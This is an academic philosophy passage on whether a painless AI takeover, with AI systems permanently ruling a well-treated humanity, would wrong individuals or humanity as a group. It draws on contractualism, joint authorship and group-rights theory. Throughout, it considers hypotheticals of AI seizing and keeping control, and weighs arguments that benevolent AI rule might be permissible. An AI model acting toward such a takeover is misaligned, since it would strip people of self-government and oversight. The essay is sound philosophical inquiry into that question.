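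Shared intentions are difficult to find in a large country. Bratman mostly discusses small groups, in which everybody knows what the others intend. Lovett and Zuehl say that requiring such knowledge is implausibly demanding for large groups, but they leave open what should replace it. In *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, Neufeld (2018) argues that citizens can share a policy of deciding fundamental questions only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. They can do so if each has good grounds to believe that enough of the others share the policy and reliably act on it. Citizens don't need to know how their neighbours vote, since they can learn from a free press whether officials keep to the policy and from election results whether voters punish those who break it.

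This could work for a country like Denmark, but humanity has no common elections to provide the evidence. In a chapter on whether everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, Stilz observes that worldwide media and social networks connect mainly elites, and that an ordinary person in the Netherlands would struggle to understand the interests of people in the Central African Republic. She gives this as a reason for her doubts about global democracy, but the same lack of connection would also make it hard for people to respond to one another's plans.

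So the most plausible version of premise 2 is that people are joint authors of many smaller common lives, as citizens of states, members of indigenous nations and residents of towns. A takeover that ended all of these at once would be a loss for nearly everyone, and this may be what many people mean by humanity's loss. On this reading, "humanity" means all the people who lose something, and the whole species need not have a shared project for the takeover to destroy.

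We can test this reading with Bales's case, in which AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and humanity continues to run its own affairs. Nobody would lose any authorship she already had. Each person could complain only that people worldwide might one day have formed a shared intention and now never can, which is a remote prospect for anyone alive today. If this takeover still seems like a disaster, the loss of joint authorship does not explain why.

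### What the takeover would leave

The original painless takeover might also leave much joint authorship in place. AI systems could decide the future of civilisation without controlling how a town runs its schools. Stilz imagines the Navajo Nation choosing whether its elementary schools should teach only in English or in Navajo, and people might still make decisions like this under AI rule. They would also go on authoring their marriages, businesses and bands together.

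Lovett and Zuehl's own arguments make it hard to dismiss local self-rule as minor. They think that small communities often achieve self-rule better than large ones, because their members disagree less, and that being an author of one's own affairs matters more than being an author of other people's. If authorship does not weaken as the group grows, it presumably does not strengthen either, so being one of 300 million authors need not be worth more than being one of 3,000. A woman who still has her village council might therefore have kept most of what, according to the argument, she lost.

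One reply is that the council would survive only with the AI systems' permission. Lovett and Zuehl describe a country that elects a right-wing party, where a foreign power would have put the same party in office if the Communists had won. They think this impairs the people's authorship even though the foreign power never had to act. A village's authorship would be impaired in the same way if the AI systems would have reversed a different decision, but not if they would have accepted whatever the village chose.

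Another reply is that the choices left to the village might be trivial. Lovett and Zuehl say someone choosing among five hundred nearly identical brands of cereal has little authorship over her breakfast. If AI systems had already settled the region's economy, climate and technology, the council might have only choices like this. But Lovett and Zuehl think authorship depends on whether people see their options as importantly different. Villagers who care more about their school than about other planets might not feel they have lost much.

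People might also choose AI rule together. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies whose elders make the decisions but could easily lose their position if people stopped supporting them. They say the members are joint authors of their being ruled by the elders, though not of what the elders decide. A generation that jointly chose a permanent AI takeover could likewise be its author. But its grandchildren, like the subjects of a popular dictator whom nobody can remove, would have no say in who ruled them, even if they approved.

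### How much the loss weighs

Even if joint authorship is valuable and the takeover ends much of it, we still have to ask how serious each person's loss is. Defenders of joint authorship do not treat its value as overriding. Lovett and Zuehl say that a society as unjust as ours has weighty reasons to adopt the legislative algorithm, despite what we would lose. Stilz says that a group that is justly treated and has the vote, but feels persistently alienated from its institutions, has a weaker claim to new political boundaries than one that is also oppressed and unrepresented. She thinks even the weaker claim can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on other people. People in the painless takeover would be well treated but have no vote, so their claim might be somewhat stronger than the alienated group's.

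People's choices also suggest that the loss is moderate. Millions of people have moved to countries where they cannot vote, for better wages or a safer life, and many think it was worth it. The comparison understates the loss in the takeover, since a migrant chose to move and can often keep her vote at home, go back, or become a citizen of her new country. But it would be surprising if a good that so many people willingly give up for years were as important as life or health.

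A moderate loss still weighs far more than the loss of an eight-billionth of a say. In the example of the thousand patients, where each illness had a weight of 10,000, suppose Ana's lost authorship has a weight of 500 and her lost influence a weight of 1. She still fails the one-against-one test. But under Scanlon's revised test, if 20 such losses can counterbalance one illness, then 20,000 other objectors can counterbalance all the patients, instead of the 10 million needed before. It is also easier to believe that a loss of this size is relevant to a decision about somebody's illness. Ana could then reject the principle, and her own complaint would be substantial.

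These weights are invented, and the literature on joint authorship doesn't provide real ones. But on any plausible weighting, one person's lost authorship is less serious than the death of the woman whose disease only the AI systems could cure. Ana's complaint could defeat that woman's only because so many other people would lose their authorship too.

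## Claims held by humanity as a group

If the case against the takeover depends on so many people's losses, it might be simpler to say that they share one strong claim, or that humanity itself has one. Scanlon lets only individuals reject principles, so he can use neither idea. But many philosophers who write about nations, languages and indigenous peoples think that groups have claims, including some who insist that only individuals ultimately matter.

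### "Their" claim and "its" claim

Ten farmers who dig a well can own it in two ways. They can own it jointly, so that it belongs to them together and none of them can sell it alone. Or they can set up a company to own it, and the well will still belong to the company after all ten have sold their shares.

Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights, distinguishes two kinds of moral claim. People have a joint claim when they hold it together and none of them holds it alone. A group has a corporate claim when it holds the claim as a single entity with its own moral standing. Jones calls the joint kind "collective", a word many other writers use for the corporate kind.

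Someone who doubts that humanity is anything more than individual human beings has a reason to deny that it has corporate claims. That doubt is not a reason to deny joint claims, because individuals hold them jointly. Peter Jones therefore thinks a joint claim could be a human right, but a corporate claim could not plausibly be one because its holder is not a human being.

### Raz's conditions for a joint claim

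The most influential account of joint claims comes from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, a group of people has a collective right when three conditions hold:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies putting somebody under a duty.
2. People have this interest, as members of the group, in a public good, and the right is to that good because it serves their interest as members.
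3. No single member's interest in the good is enough by itself to justify the duty.

Peter Jones gives the example of a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too weak to oblige the city to build them, but the interest that all the pedestrians share may be strong enough. If so, the pedestrians together have a right to the walkways that none of them has alone.

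The painless takeover seems to meet the condition about interests, since people have reason to want security and a part in governing themselves. The condition about public goods is harder to apply. A good is public for a group if it is available to all members and one member's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. A vote is not public in this sense, because governments can refuse it to some people and often have. But if humans rather than AI systems decide what happens to the planet, that is a fact about everyone's situation at once. A joint claim therefore has to be a claim to humans governing the common future, not to any particular person having a say.

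The pedestrians also show that a group can have a joint claim without being organised. They have no committee or common culture, and only a shared interest makes them a group. So humanity's lack of common institutions does not prevent its members from having a joint claim.

Whether one person's interest in humanity's self-determination is a sufficient reason not to carry out a takeover depends on what the takeover offers. If it benefits nobody, each person's interest is sufficient, so there are 8 billion individual claims. There is then no joint claim on Raz's definition, which requires that no single person's interest be sufficient. If the takeover brings the only cure for a thousand patients, it is hard to believe that they must stay ill for the sake of one person. Perhaps they must do so for the sake of billions, and then the billions have a joint claim.

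The individualist restriction blocks joint claims because a contractualist looks for one person whose own reason is strong enough to reject the principle, and a joint claim exists only where no single person's interest is strong enough. Scanlon's revised theory is closer to Raz's, and the two may even forbid the same takeovers. But Scanlon would still count a takeover as 8 billion separate small wrongs, while Raz would count it as the violation of a single right, which can be weightier the more people share it.

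Joint claims would therefore explain how the takeover could be a grave wrong without gravely wronging anyone in particular, which contractualists have found difficult to explain. But the same reasoning applies to the football match. The viewers share an interest in a public good, the broadcast, and no single viewer's interest is enough to oblige the station to keep transmitting. If there were enough viewers, they might together have a right that the station leave the technician in the transmitter room. Raz could say that no number of viewers would be enough, but his three conditions don't explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Réaume and Yael Tamir are among those who object to deriving rights from added-up interests, because people usually value rights as protection against such reasoning. The encyclopedia's own view is that numbers are hard to ignore in some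 cases, such as when a state must decide which minority languages to use in public services.

For Raz, the interests behind a right need not all belong to the people who hold it. Journalists have a right to protect their sources partly because the public benefits from a free press. Likewise, people alive today might have a joint claim against the takeover, based partly on the interests of later generations, who would do most of humanity's governing. This argument works only if we can make sense of protecting people who might not exist if we chose differently.

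### Preda's objections

Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, argues that individual interests can't give a group a right of its own, however many people share them. If each interest is too weak alone to support a right, she doubts that sharing it helps, because sharing does not seem to make the interest itself more important. An orchestra can produce something that none of its players could, because they play different parts. She compares a shared interest to an orchestra in which everybody plays the same note, which only makes the note louder.

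Sharing increases the number of people who would benefit from a duty, and Preda accepts that this may be enough to justify the duty, but she denies that the group must then hold the corresponding right. In a class action, for example, many people may need to combine their interests to establish that a company has broken its duty, but the rights it violated were those of the individual customers. On this view, it might take 8 billion interests to justify a duty not to carry out the takeover, but anyone who broke that duty would wrong each person, not the group. This is close to Scanlon's revised theory, except that Preda does not object to justifying a duty by the total of people's interests.

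She also takes "jointly" strictly, so that every member is necessary, as each person's effort is when several people lift a heavy piece of furniture. If cyclists held a right to a cycle path in this way, they would lose it when one of them moved to another city, which is absurd. The problem would be worse for humanity, because roughly four people are born and two die every second, so the holder of its claim would change several times a second. This objection seems less serious. Peter Jones replies that the members of many groups change constantly, and that this matters little in practice as long as the members' interests stay much the same. Individual births and deaths do not change people's interest in self-government.

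Preda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a group cannot hold a joint claim against its own members, because nobody can have a claim against herself. A self-governing nation makes rules that bind its members as well as keeping outsiders away, so she concludes that any right a nation has to self-determination must be corporate. People who object to the takeover need only the part of the right that keeps outsiders away. If the AI systems are responsible for the takeover, they are outsiders and the objection does not apply. But the engineers and executives who built them are human, so if all human beings jointly hold a claim against the builders, the builders partly hold it against themselves.

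If only the other people hold the claim, then it is a claim that some human beings have against others, not one that humanity holds. This is particularly awkward if humanity loses control gradually, with nearly everyone handing over a few decisions, because most of the people making the claim would then also be among those it is made against.

### Nations as encompassing groups

Preda notes that Raz himself went beyond shared interests when he wrote about nations. In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) say that a group has interests that cannot be reduced to those of individuals. For example, a moon landing may serve the United States' interests by making the world admire the country more, without necessarily benefiting Americans. But they add that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, so other things being equal, the interests of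 a larger group matter more.

Margalit and Raz think the right to self-determination belongs to what they call encompassing groups. An encompassing group has a culture that affects many important parts of life and shapes people who grow up among its members. The members recognise one another as members, and membership is an important part of how they see themselves. They do not have to achieve anything to belong, and there are too many of them to all know each other personally. Nations often fit this description, but fiction readers and supporters of Tottenham's football club do not.

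Humanity only partly fits the description of a group that can claim self-determination. It is large, people belong to it without having to achieve anything, and they easily recognise each other as members. But it has no single culture, and being human is rarely a distinctive part of a person's identity, because everyone she meets is human too. That might change if people lived among AI systems every day. Humanity might then develop the identity it needs for a claim to self-determination at about the time it lost control.

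Margalit and Raz say that almost everyone belongs to at least one encompassing group, so nations and similar groups could together object on behalf of nearly the whole species. But it isn't clear that their argument gives these groups much to object to. Their case for self-government is instrumental: groups without it have often suffered persecution, contempt or neglect, and the members are best placed to judge whether this is likely. They reject the argument that people's need to express their group membership in politics makes self-government valuable in itself. A Welsh woman, for instance, can express her identity in British politics, and in normal times she may ignore politics altogether.

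Margalit and Raz say that an impartial tribunal with the power to decide which groups should govern themselves, and to enforce its decisions, would be far better than letting each group judge its own case. They give the decision to the groups because no such tribunal exists. In the painless takeover, the AI systems might be such a tribunal. They could protect every culture from persecution and, if reliable, could do so better than national governments do. The tribunal Margalit and Raz describe would still let some groups govern themselves, which the takeover does not. But on an instrumental view, a group that prospers anyway has little reason to complain about losing self-government.

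Two parts of the argument would still count against the takeover. First, people's well-being depends partly on how they feel about their situation, so a group that felt humiliated by AI rule would have lost something even if the AI systems respected it. Second, political activity must remain open to everybody, whether or not they take part, and the takeover closes it off for the largest questions. But Margalit and Raz say that the option to take part has value for individuals, so this second point supports complaints by individuals more directly than any claim by a nation.

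### The paradox of group autonomy

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman hold a position between individualism and full belief in corporate claims. They say that only the lives of individuals ultimately matter, but that a legitimate state has an irreducibly collective right to self-determination. They consider a state legitimate if it adequately protects its members' human rights and respects the rights of everyone else. Wellman (2003) had already asked, in *The Paradox of Group Autonomy*, whether we can explain why we should respect a group's self-determination if only individual persons are of ultimate moral value.

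Suppose 600,000 of a country's million voters vote against joining a larger neighbour and the other 400,000 vote in favour. The neighbour annexes the country anyway and treats everybody well. No single citizen was entitled to decide the matter for the country, so the neighbour has not overruled a decision that belonged to any one of them, and it has given 400,000 of them what they voted for. The victim therefore seems to be the people as a whole. But if only individuals ultimately matter, it's puzzling how anyone could wrong a people without wronging some person.

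van der Vossen (2016), in *Self-Determination and Moral Variation*, reports one solution from Wellman's later work, which is that outsiders who interfere with a state show disrespect for what its people achieved together in creating it. This would explain why the annexation is wrong. It would also give the Danes an objection to the painless takeover. But humanity as a whole has not created a state, and people who live under a dictatorship may not have created theirs in any sense that deserves respect. Altman and Wellman's test of legitimacy causes a further difficulty. AI rulers who protected everybody's human rights would do much of what makes a state legitimate. And because Altman and Wellman deny that there is a human right to democracy, an individual could not object simply that she had no vote. Their case against the takeover would have to rest on the rights of the legitimate states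 that existed before it.

van der Vossen tries to show how a group can decide something that does not reduce to its members' decisions, without supposing that the group has a mysterious existence of its own. His example is about economic justice, but it works equally well for AI. A council of three will hand over control to AI systems only if it believes that the systems are reliable and that people would be better off under them. Xavier thinks the systems are reliable but would not make people better off. Yasmin thinks they would make people better off but are not reliable. Zoe believes both. A majority of the council accepts each condition, but Xavier and Yasmin both oppose the handover, so a majority also rejects the conclusion.

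To avoid contradicting itself, the council must either hand over control, which most of its members oppose, or refuse and deny something most of them believe. Either way, its position depends entirely on its members' opinions but differs from the majority's on at least one question. Van der Vossen thinks such positions can be valuable because people who disagree can settle on them without anyone simply getting their way.

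He doubts, however, that states are self-determining groups in this sense, because most citizens never joined. He imagines that Donna's neighbours declare that everyone in the neighbourhood donates a kidney. Donna doesn't become obliged to donate one by staying in her house, and citizens likewise don't take on the state's norms just by living ordinary lives in it. Human beings have even less choice about belonging to humanity, since they can't emigrate. This is a good reason to doubt that humanity could bind its members, but the objection to the takeover requires only that others leave them free to govern themselves, not that they obey humanity. The greater difficulty is that humanity, unlike the council of three, has no voting procedure.

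Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, defends the middle position by separating why anything matters from what we should assess. Even if all value comes from individual lives, it may still be right to ask how well off a group is. When women in some countries changed what society expected of them in the twentieth century, they affected the lives of people who had not yet been born. Nobody could have identified those people, but we can say that the position of women improved. Similarly, we could say that permanent AI rule would worsen the position of humanity, even though we can't say which individuals would live under it. Lyon doesn't discuss whether groups also have rights, so the argument shows how we might describe humanity's loss but not that humanity has a claim.

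The position becomes hard to maintain when we use it to justify a decision to a person. Suppose we tell one of the thousand patients that she cannot have the AI systems' cure because humanity has a right to govern itself, and she asks why that right should count for more than her health. We might tell her what self-government does for Ana and for each other person, but then humanity's right has no more weight than the individual complaints we have already considered. We might tell her that the benefits to everyone add up to a great deal, but contractualism does not allow summing them across people. Or we might say that humanity's self-government matters apart from its value to anyone, but then we have given up the claim that only individuals ultimately matter.

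A contractualist can therefore accept the middle position as an account of who is entitled to decide, because individuals may have good reasons to leave that decision to humanity. But this would give the patients no further reason to accept the result.

### Whether humanity can have claims of its own

Philosophers have two main theories about what it takes to have a right, and these set different conditions for humanity to have a corporate claim. On the choice theory, a right-holder must be able to choose whether others have to perform the duties that go with the right, so a group must be capable of acting. On the interest theory, a group must have interests that other people's duties can protect.

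French thinks a group is a moral person if it can have purposes and plans, make rational decisions about them, and change its behaviour in response to events and moral criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the Gulf Oil Corporation could do this because it had a decision-making structure and explicit policies. If Gulf Oil bought a property or polluted a river, its rights and responsibilities did not divide up completely among the people who worked for it. A crowd's rights and responsibilities do divide up this way, so on French's view any claim of an unorganised humanity is only a collection of individual claims.

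Christian List and Philip Pettit require a group agent to have beliefs and desires, to act on them, and to be reasonably consistent. A group that decides everything by majority vote may fail this requirement even if all its members are consistent, as the council of three shows. *Global Individualism and Group Agency* (Couto 2021) describes Pettit's example of a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on other things too. The party could not do all of this without borrowing. Pettit proposes that the party treat its earlier decisions as binding and accept what follows from them, even when most members would now vote differently. A party that does this has what Pettit calls a mind of its own.

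For a group agent to be morally responsible, List and Pettit also require it to face a morally significant choice, to be able to understand the relevant evidence, and to have enough control to choose between the options. Humanity faces such a choice about AI, and some of its members understand much of the evidence. But humanity cannot control what it does as a group, and Couto denies that a social class can be a group agent for the same reason. The United Nations may be a group agent, but it is an organisation of governments, so a wrong to it is not in itself a wrong to humanity.

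If group agency is what matters, the date of an AI takeover makes a strange difference. Suppose governments would have set up a world assembly with real authority in 2060. AI systems that took control in 2061 would wrong a group agent, but if they took control in 2059 they would not, even though they would prevent the assembly from ever existing. An assembly that never exists has no complaint about this. The people who would have created it do, but each would be complaining about her own lost opportunity.

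The interest theory looks more promising for humanity. Keith Graham points out that a group can do well or badly, or suffer injustice, even if it can't act. Dwight Newman gives the most detailed account of this kind, and applies it to groups as different as churches and hockey teams. On his view, a collectivity is a group committed to central values, with a structure that determines who belongs. It remains the same group when its members change, and its interests are whatever makes its life go better as a collectivity.

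Humanity seems to remain the same group as its members change. It reached Australia tens of thousands of years ago and the Moon in 1969, and people do not usually think two different groups did these things. This gives corporate claims an advantage over those of future people, who cannot complain that the takeover made them worse off. If humanity is the same group now and in 2500, the takeover could leave it worse off in 2500 than it would otherwise have been, whichever individuals belong to it then.

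But to say that humanity is worse off, we need to know what is good for it. A hockey team is committed to winning matches, so we can easily tell what is bad for it. Humanity has not committed itself to any central values. By the standards a biologist might apply to a species, it could be flourishing under AI rule if its population had grown and its risk of extinction had fallen. Someone who thinks humanity would still be badly off has to assume that governing itself is part of its good, and a person who doubts that the takeover is a loss will not grant this.

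For Newman, what ultimately matters is also the well-being of individual human beings, and a group can make legitimate demands on its members only if those demands serve their interests. Miodrag Jovanović, by contrast, thinks that a group can have value independent of what it contributes to its members' lives, and that this explains why the law gives nations rights to self-determination. He attributes such rights to groups that exist before any law recognises them, such as national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and not to business corporations. He doesn't include humanity, although it also existed before any law.

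If Jovanović's view extended to humanity, humanity could have a serious claim against the takeover even if every human being were content. But this view is also the hardest to defend to someone who doesn't already hold it. Michael Hartney, for example, argues that collective entities have only the value they contribute to the lives of individuals, and other critics point out that groups do not feel anything. The painless takeover will not settle this disagreement about what has value, because people who share Hartney's view will think a takeover in which nobody loses anything is harmless.

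### What if a group could reject principles?

We could change contractualism so that an act is wrong if any person or group could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. This would not be absurd for organised groups. On List and Pettit's account, a group is a person if it can make agreements, honour its obligations and hold others to theirs. We can justify a principle to a university or a trade union by writing to it, and it can reply with objections.

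However, the change would benefit the wrong groups. Couto discusses a problem that Frank Hindriks calls the corporate autonomy problem. If groups have moral standing because they are agents, it is hard to explain why sophisticated ones should not have all the rights that people have, including the right to vote. List answers that the most important rights belong only to beings with conscious experience, which groups lack. Couto thinks it may be arbitrary to base the right to vote on consciousness rather than on the ability to decide. If agency is enough, a company that builds AI systems could reject a principle that forbids the takeover, and presumably so could AI systems that made and kept agreements, but humanity could not reject any principle.

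If having interests is enough for a group to be able to reject principles, humanity might qualify, but so might many other groups. Couto considers group agents taking part in John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing their own position in it. He suggests that groups might have an unfair advantage because they can pool their members' judgements, and that they might be more willing than individuals to take risks. These differences matter less in Scanlon's theory, where the outcome depends on the strength of people's reasons rather than their skill in bargaining. But a contractualist would still have to say how strong a group's reasons are.

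It is hard to see how to weigh humanity's claim as a group. If it counts as much as one person's claim of similar seriousness, then the self-government of the whole species would weigh no more than that of a village, which would be odd. If the claim gets stronger as the group gets larger, as Margalit and Raz's view suggests, its strength seems to come from adding up what individuals lose. The individualist restriction would then have no effect, because people could avoid it by forming a group.

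Adding a group claim to individual claims also risks counting the same loss twice. Suppose AI systems abolish a village council, and each of the 100 villagers loses joint authorship with a weight of 500, for a total of 50,000. If the village also has a claim of 50,000 because its members have lost their council, the total becomes 100,000, although nothing more has happened to anyone. English company law avoids a similar problem. When someone defrauds a company, the shareholders generally cannot sue for the fall in the value of their shares, because the company can recover the money itself.

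A contractualist could follow this example and let either the villagers or the village complain, but not both. Rovane (2014) argues that human beings do not remain agents in their own right when they constitute a group agent, which suggests a reason for listening only to the group. But it would be strange for a contractualist to accept this, because people would lose their right to object by organising themselves. Alternatively, the group's claim could cover only what the members' claims leave out. Anyone who thinks humanity has a claim would then have to find a loss that belongs to no individual.

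### Who could give the claim up

People can often give up a claim by agreeing to what would otherwise wrong them. Ana could agree to AI rule on her own behalf, but not on Ben's. If humanity has a claim, we should be able to say who could agree on humanity's behalf.

If the ten farmers own a well jointly, they can sell it only if all ten agree. If humanity's joint claim works in the same way, one person could keep 8 billion people under human rule by refusing to give it up. If a majority is enough, we need to explain to the minority why the majority can give up something the minority also holds. If a company owns the well, its directors can sell it, but humanity has no directors. Perhaps, then, nobody could give up humanity's corporate claim, even if every human wanted to. Otherwise, some government or organisation would have to speak for humanity, and the organisations that wanted the takeover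 would have the strongest reason to volunteer.

Margalit and Raz consider how large a majority a nation needs to become independent. Because the decision is long-lasting and hard to reverse, they say a simple majority may not be enough. An overwhelming majority must want independence, and that wish must reflect deep and lasting feelings. A permanent AI takeover would be much harder to reverse, so a 60 per cent vote for AI rule would not be enough. Even if 95 per cent voted in favour, about 400 million people would be against. If the only claim belonged to humanity, these people would have no claim left once humanity had given it up. A contractualist would still consider their individual objections, whatever humanity had decided.

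### Claims against humanity's own members

People who distrust group rights usually worry that groups will use those rights against their own members. Peter Jones describes a footballer whose club drops him because he isn't playing well enough. As a member he shares the club's interest in fielding a strong team, although he personally would like to stay on the team. This is a minor misfortune, and he can join another club. But if humanity has a corporate claim to govern itself, the thousand patients share its interest in the same way. That claim might prevent them from getting their cure, and they cannot leave humanity.

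If humanity held the claim as a group, persecuted minorities who would be safer under AI rule would be worse off, because the majority might insist that humans must rule all humans. Preda warns that the people who speak for a group's interests are usually its more powerful members. A joint claim would be somewhat less dangerous, because it rests only on the interests of the people who hold it. But a large enough majority could still outweigh a minority with more at stake.

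Defenders of group rights reply that tennis clubs, churches and political parties regularly make decisions that bind their members, and that a people's right to govern itself is normally limited by its members' human rights. Some add that groups protect individuals from states that would otherwise be too powerful. This last reply works well for the takeover, because humanity's claim would mainly be against the AI systems and their builders, who would have far more power than any minority's neighbours. As a more general safeguard, List and Pettit propose that groups should have only those rights that benefit individuals. Newman's requirement that a group's demands serve its members has a similar purpose.

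These safeguards make group claims less dangerous by tying them to the interests of individuals. If humanity's claim to govern itself depends on benefits to individuals, it can be serious only if self-government benefits them greatly, and then they already have serious complaints about losing it. Someone who thinks the takeover is a disaster even though each person loses little needs a group claim without this limit, and the patients would have good reason to fear such a claim.

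## Whether anything is left when every individual complaint is answered

Anyone who thinks the takeover would be a disaster regardless of how it affected particular people can test this belief by imagining a takeover that nobody has a complaint about. If something still seems wrong with it, individual complaints can't be the whole explanation.

Philosophers have asked a similar question about human extinction. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, so many philosophers think the deaths are not all that would be terrible about extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) contrasts such further-loss views with equivalence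 views, on which extinction is bad or wrong only if there is something bad or wrong about how it happens. Scanlon's contractualism resembles an equivalence view of the takeover, since it implies that the takeover can be wrong only because of what it does to each person.

We can state the argument against reduction in three premises.

1. There could be a painless takeover about which no individual has an outstanding complaint, because each person has waived it, has received full compensation, or never had one.
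2. That takeover would still be wrong, or at least regrettable.
3. If so, something other than individual complaints makes it wrong or regrettable.

If all three are true, humanity's loss does not reduce entirely to individual complaints.

### What it takes to answer a complaint

The situation in premise 1 is harder to bring about than it looks, because a person waives a complaint only if she understands what she is giving up and is free to refuse. If the AI systems had shaped people's beliefs and preferences until they all wanted AI rule, their agreement would not waive their complaints.

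Rulers whom nobody can remove might compensate everybody by making them rich, but a person who fears what those rulers may do later has only their promise that she can keep the money. She is fully compensated only if they pay in a form they can't take back.

We also have to leave out complaints that other people's reasons outweigh. A doctor who misses an appointment because another patient is dying acts rightly, but she still owes the first patient an explanation. Likewise, if the takeover is permissible because it cures a thousand people, and something still seems amiss, we may just be thinking of Ana, whose complaint was outweighed.

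Premise 2 makes two claims, which Parfit separates in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad, and whether we would have acted wrongly. Pessimists who think most lives contain too much suffering would answer no. Parfit finds their view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thinks our successors could prevent most suffering.

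An outcome can be regrettable even if nobody has done wrong. Suppose the last two hundred speakers of a language all decide, under no pressure, to bring up their children in English. A linguist may think this a great pity without thinking that any of them has done wrong. If the takeover is only regrettable in this way, contractualists can accept all three premises, since their theory covers only what people owe to each other. The argument is a problem for contractualism only if the takeover would wrong somebody.

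### Four versions of the takeover

Changing the details of the painless takeover helps to show what people are reacting to when they feel that something is left over.

Suppose first that the AI systems ask each person separately for permission to take control forever, and that everyone understands the question and agrees. Since young children can't understand it, suppose also that someone may answer for them. Each person has then given up her share of influence and her protection against bad rulers. She has also given up her part in joint authorship, though not necessarily through an act of joint authorship, since 8 billion separate answers need not express a shared intention. If people held a joint claim, it is gone, because every holder has released it. A corporate claim might survive, because nobody answered on behalf of humanity.

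Many of us would still have misgivings about a takeover that everyone accepted, but the people who accepted it will have children who did not. We can remove this complication by borrowing a case from Parfit, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years without having children. Suppose everyone also agrees to let AI systems make the large decisions for that time. We may regret that human history will end, but it would end whether or not people kept control. The AI rule itself does not seem seriously wrong, since these people resemble passengers who have left the navigation to the crew. Much of our misgiving about the unanimous takeover was therefore probably about the descendants of the people who agreed.

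Suppose the handover needs only a majority, and 6 billion people vote for it and 2 billion against. The dissenters still have complaints, so this case does not satisfy premise 1, but it helps distinguish those complaints. Each dissenter had as large a share of this decision as anyone else, and people who lose a fair vote can't usually complain about that. But losing an ordinary vote leaves them a share in the next one, and this vote doesn't. The majority can accept the risk of permanent rulers for themselves, but this makes the dissenters no safer. The majority may have jointly authored the handover, but the dissenters did not, and they can't reverse it later.

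These complaints would remain even if the vote had given up humanity's corporate claim. That would be surprising if individual complaints were only weaker, derivative forms of a deeper claim held by humanity.

If only ten people existed, an equal share of control would be a tenth, 800 million times as large as a share among 8 billion. If a proposal needed six votes and the other nine people tossed coins, each person would decide the result about a quarter of the time. On the influence account, taking control from ten people therefore wrongs each person far more than taking it from 8 billion does. Complaints about security and joint authorship would be about as strong as they are among 8 billion, but fewer people would have them. A joint claim would be weaker because fewer interests would support it. Whether a corporate claim would be weaker depends on whether the size of the group matters.

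Our reactions probably depend on why there are only ten. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves and cannot rebuild the population. The species has survived, but she thinks humanity is over, and she doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be comforted to learn that a few happy people were left. If our ten are survivors like these, a takeover deprives them of something, but it hardly seems a catastrophe for the species. If instead they have a store of frozen embryos and will found a population of billions, the takeover seems much graver, although the ten people's own complaints are much the same. The difference must lie in the future, either in the complaints of people not yet born or in the value of what humanity would have become.

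Finally, suppose that two hundred years have passed since the takeover and everyone alive was born under AI rule. None of them ever had control to lose, and they can't say the takeover made them worse off, since they owe their existence to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces this difficulty to an intuition Parfit described, that "what is bad must be bad for someone".

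But this applies to the original takeover two centuries ago, not to its continuation. If the AI systems could hand back control tomorrow, the people alive today would exist either way. So each of them can ask what justifies another day of AI rule, and can object to a principle that lets rulers keep people out of power forever. The takeover is the one act left to complain about only if nobody can hand control back, perhaps because the AI systems cannot change their own goals.

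Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge a further assumption, that merely possible people have no claims. If they did have claims, those who would have lived in a self-governing world might object to the takeover. But the people who exist only because of the takeover could have objected just as strongly to preventing it, and it is unclear why either objection should outweigh the other.

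### Complaints missing from the list

These cases suggest that at least some of what seems left over consists of individual complaints we overlooked, especially those of descendants. The dead may also have complaints, since they never had a chance to waive them.

Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* defends the Unfinished Business Account. Someone may make a great sacrifice, beyond her duty, because she reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. On this account, those who fail to promote that good wrong her. Kaczmarek and Beard use the account to explain why we should prevent extinction, which would cut short projects that earlier generations suffered for. It seems to fit self-government even better. Women went on hunger strike for the vote, and people in many colonies died for independence. If their descendants all cheerfully agreed to permanent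 AI rule, the hunger strikers might still have a complaint.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that it is ambiguous what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument against extinction relies on an unsupported assumption about "existential benefits". The second objection seems less troublesome for the takeover, because people go on existing and we can ask what they have been denied without first deciding whether existence is a benefit. But the ambiguity remains, because a woman who was force-fed in 1912 so that women could vote could be said to have got what she suffered for when they first voted, or to get it only for as long as they can vote.

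A contractualist also has to say how a later takeover affects the life of someone who died a century earlier. One answer is that anyone considering such a sacrifice has reason to want others not to throw away the results, but this supports only a limited complaint. If the women of some later generation don't want to vote, the hunger striker can't reasonably demand that they do, because she suffered to give them a choice. She has a better objection if they take that choice away from their granddaughters, for whom she also suffered.

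The living may have personal reasons of another kind. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will be partial, arising from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these to eventually favour ending the species. Similarly, a person who has spent forty years building a trade union or writing a constitution has a stake in whether people go on running things. If they stop, she has a complaint in the contractualist sense, because it concerns what becomes of her own life's work.

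We have to limit what counts as an individual complaint, because the reduction would be trivially true if every remaining objection counted as one. Suppose a man complains of the distress he feels because humanity no longer governs itself. If he is distressed only because he believes that self-government matters, his distress can't explain why it matters.

### Two models taken from extinction

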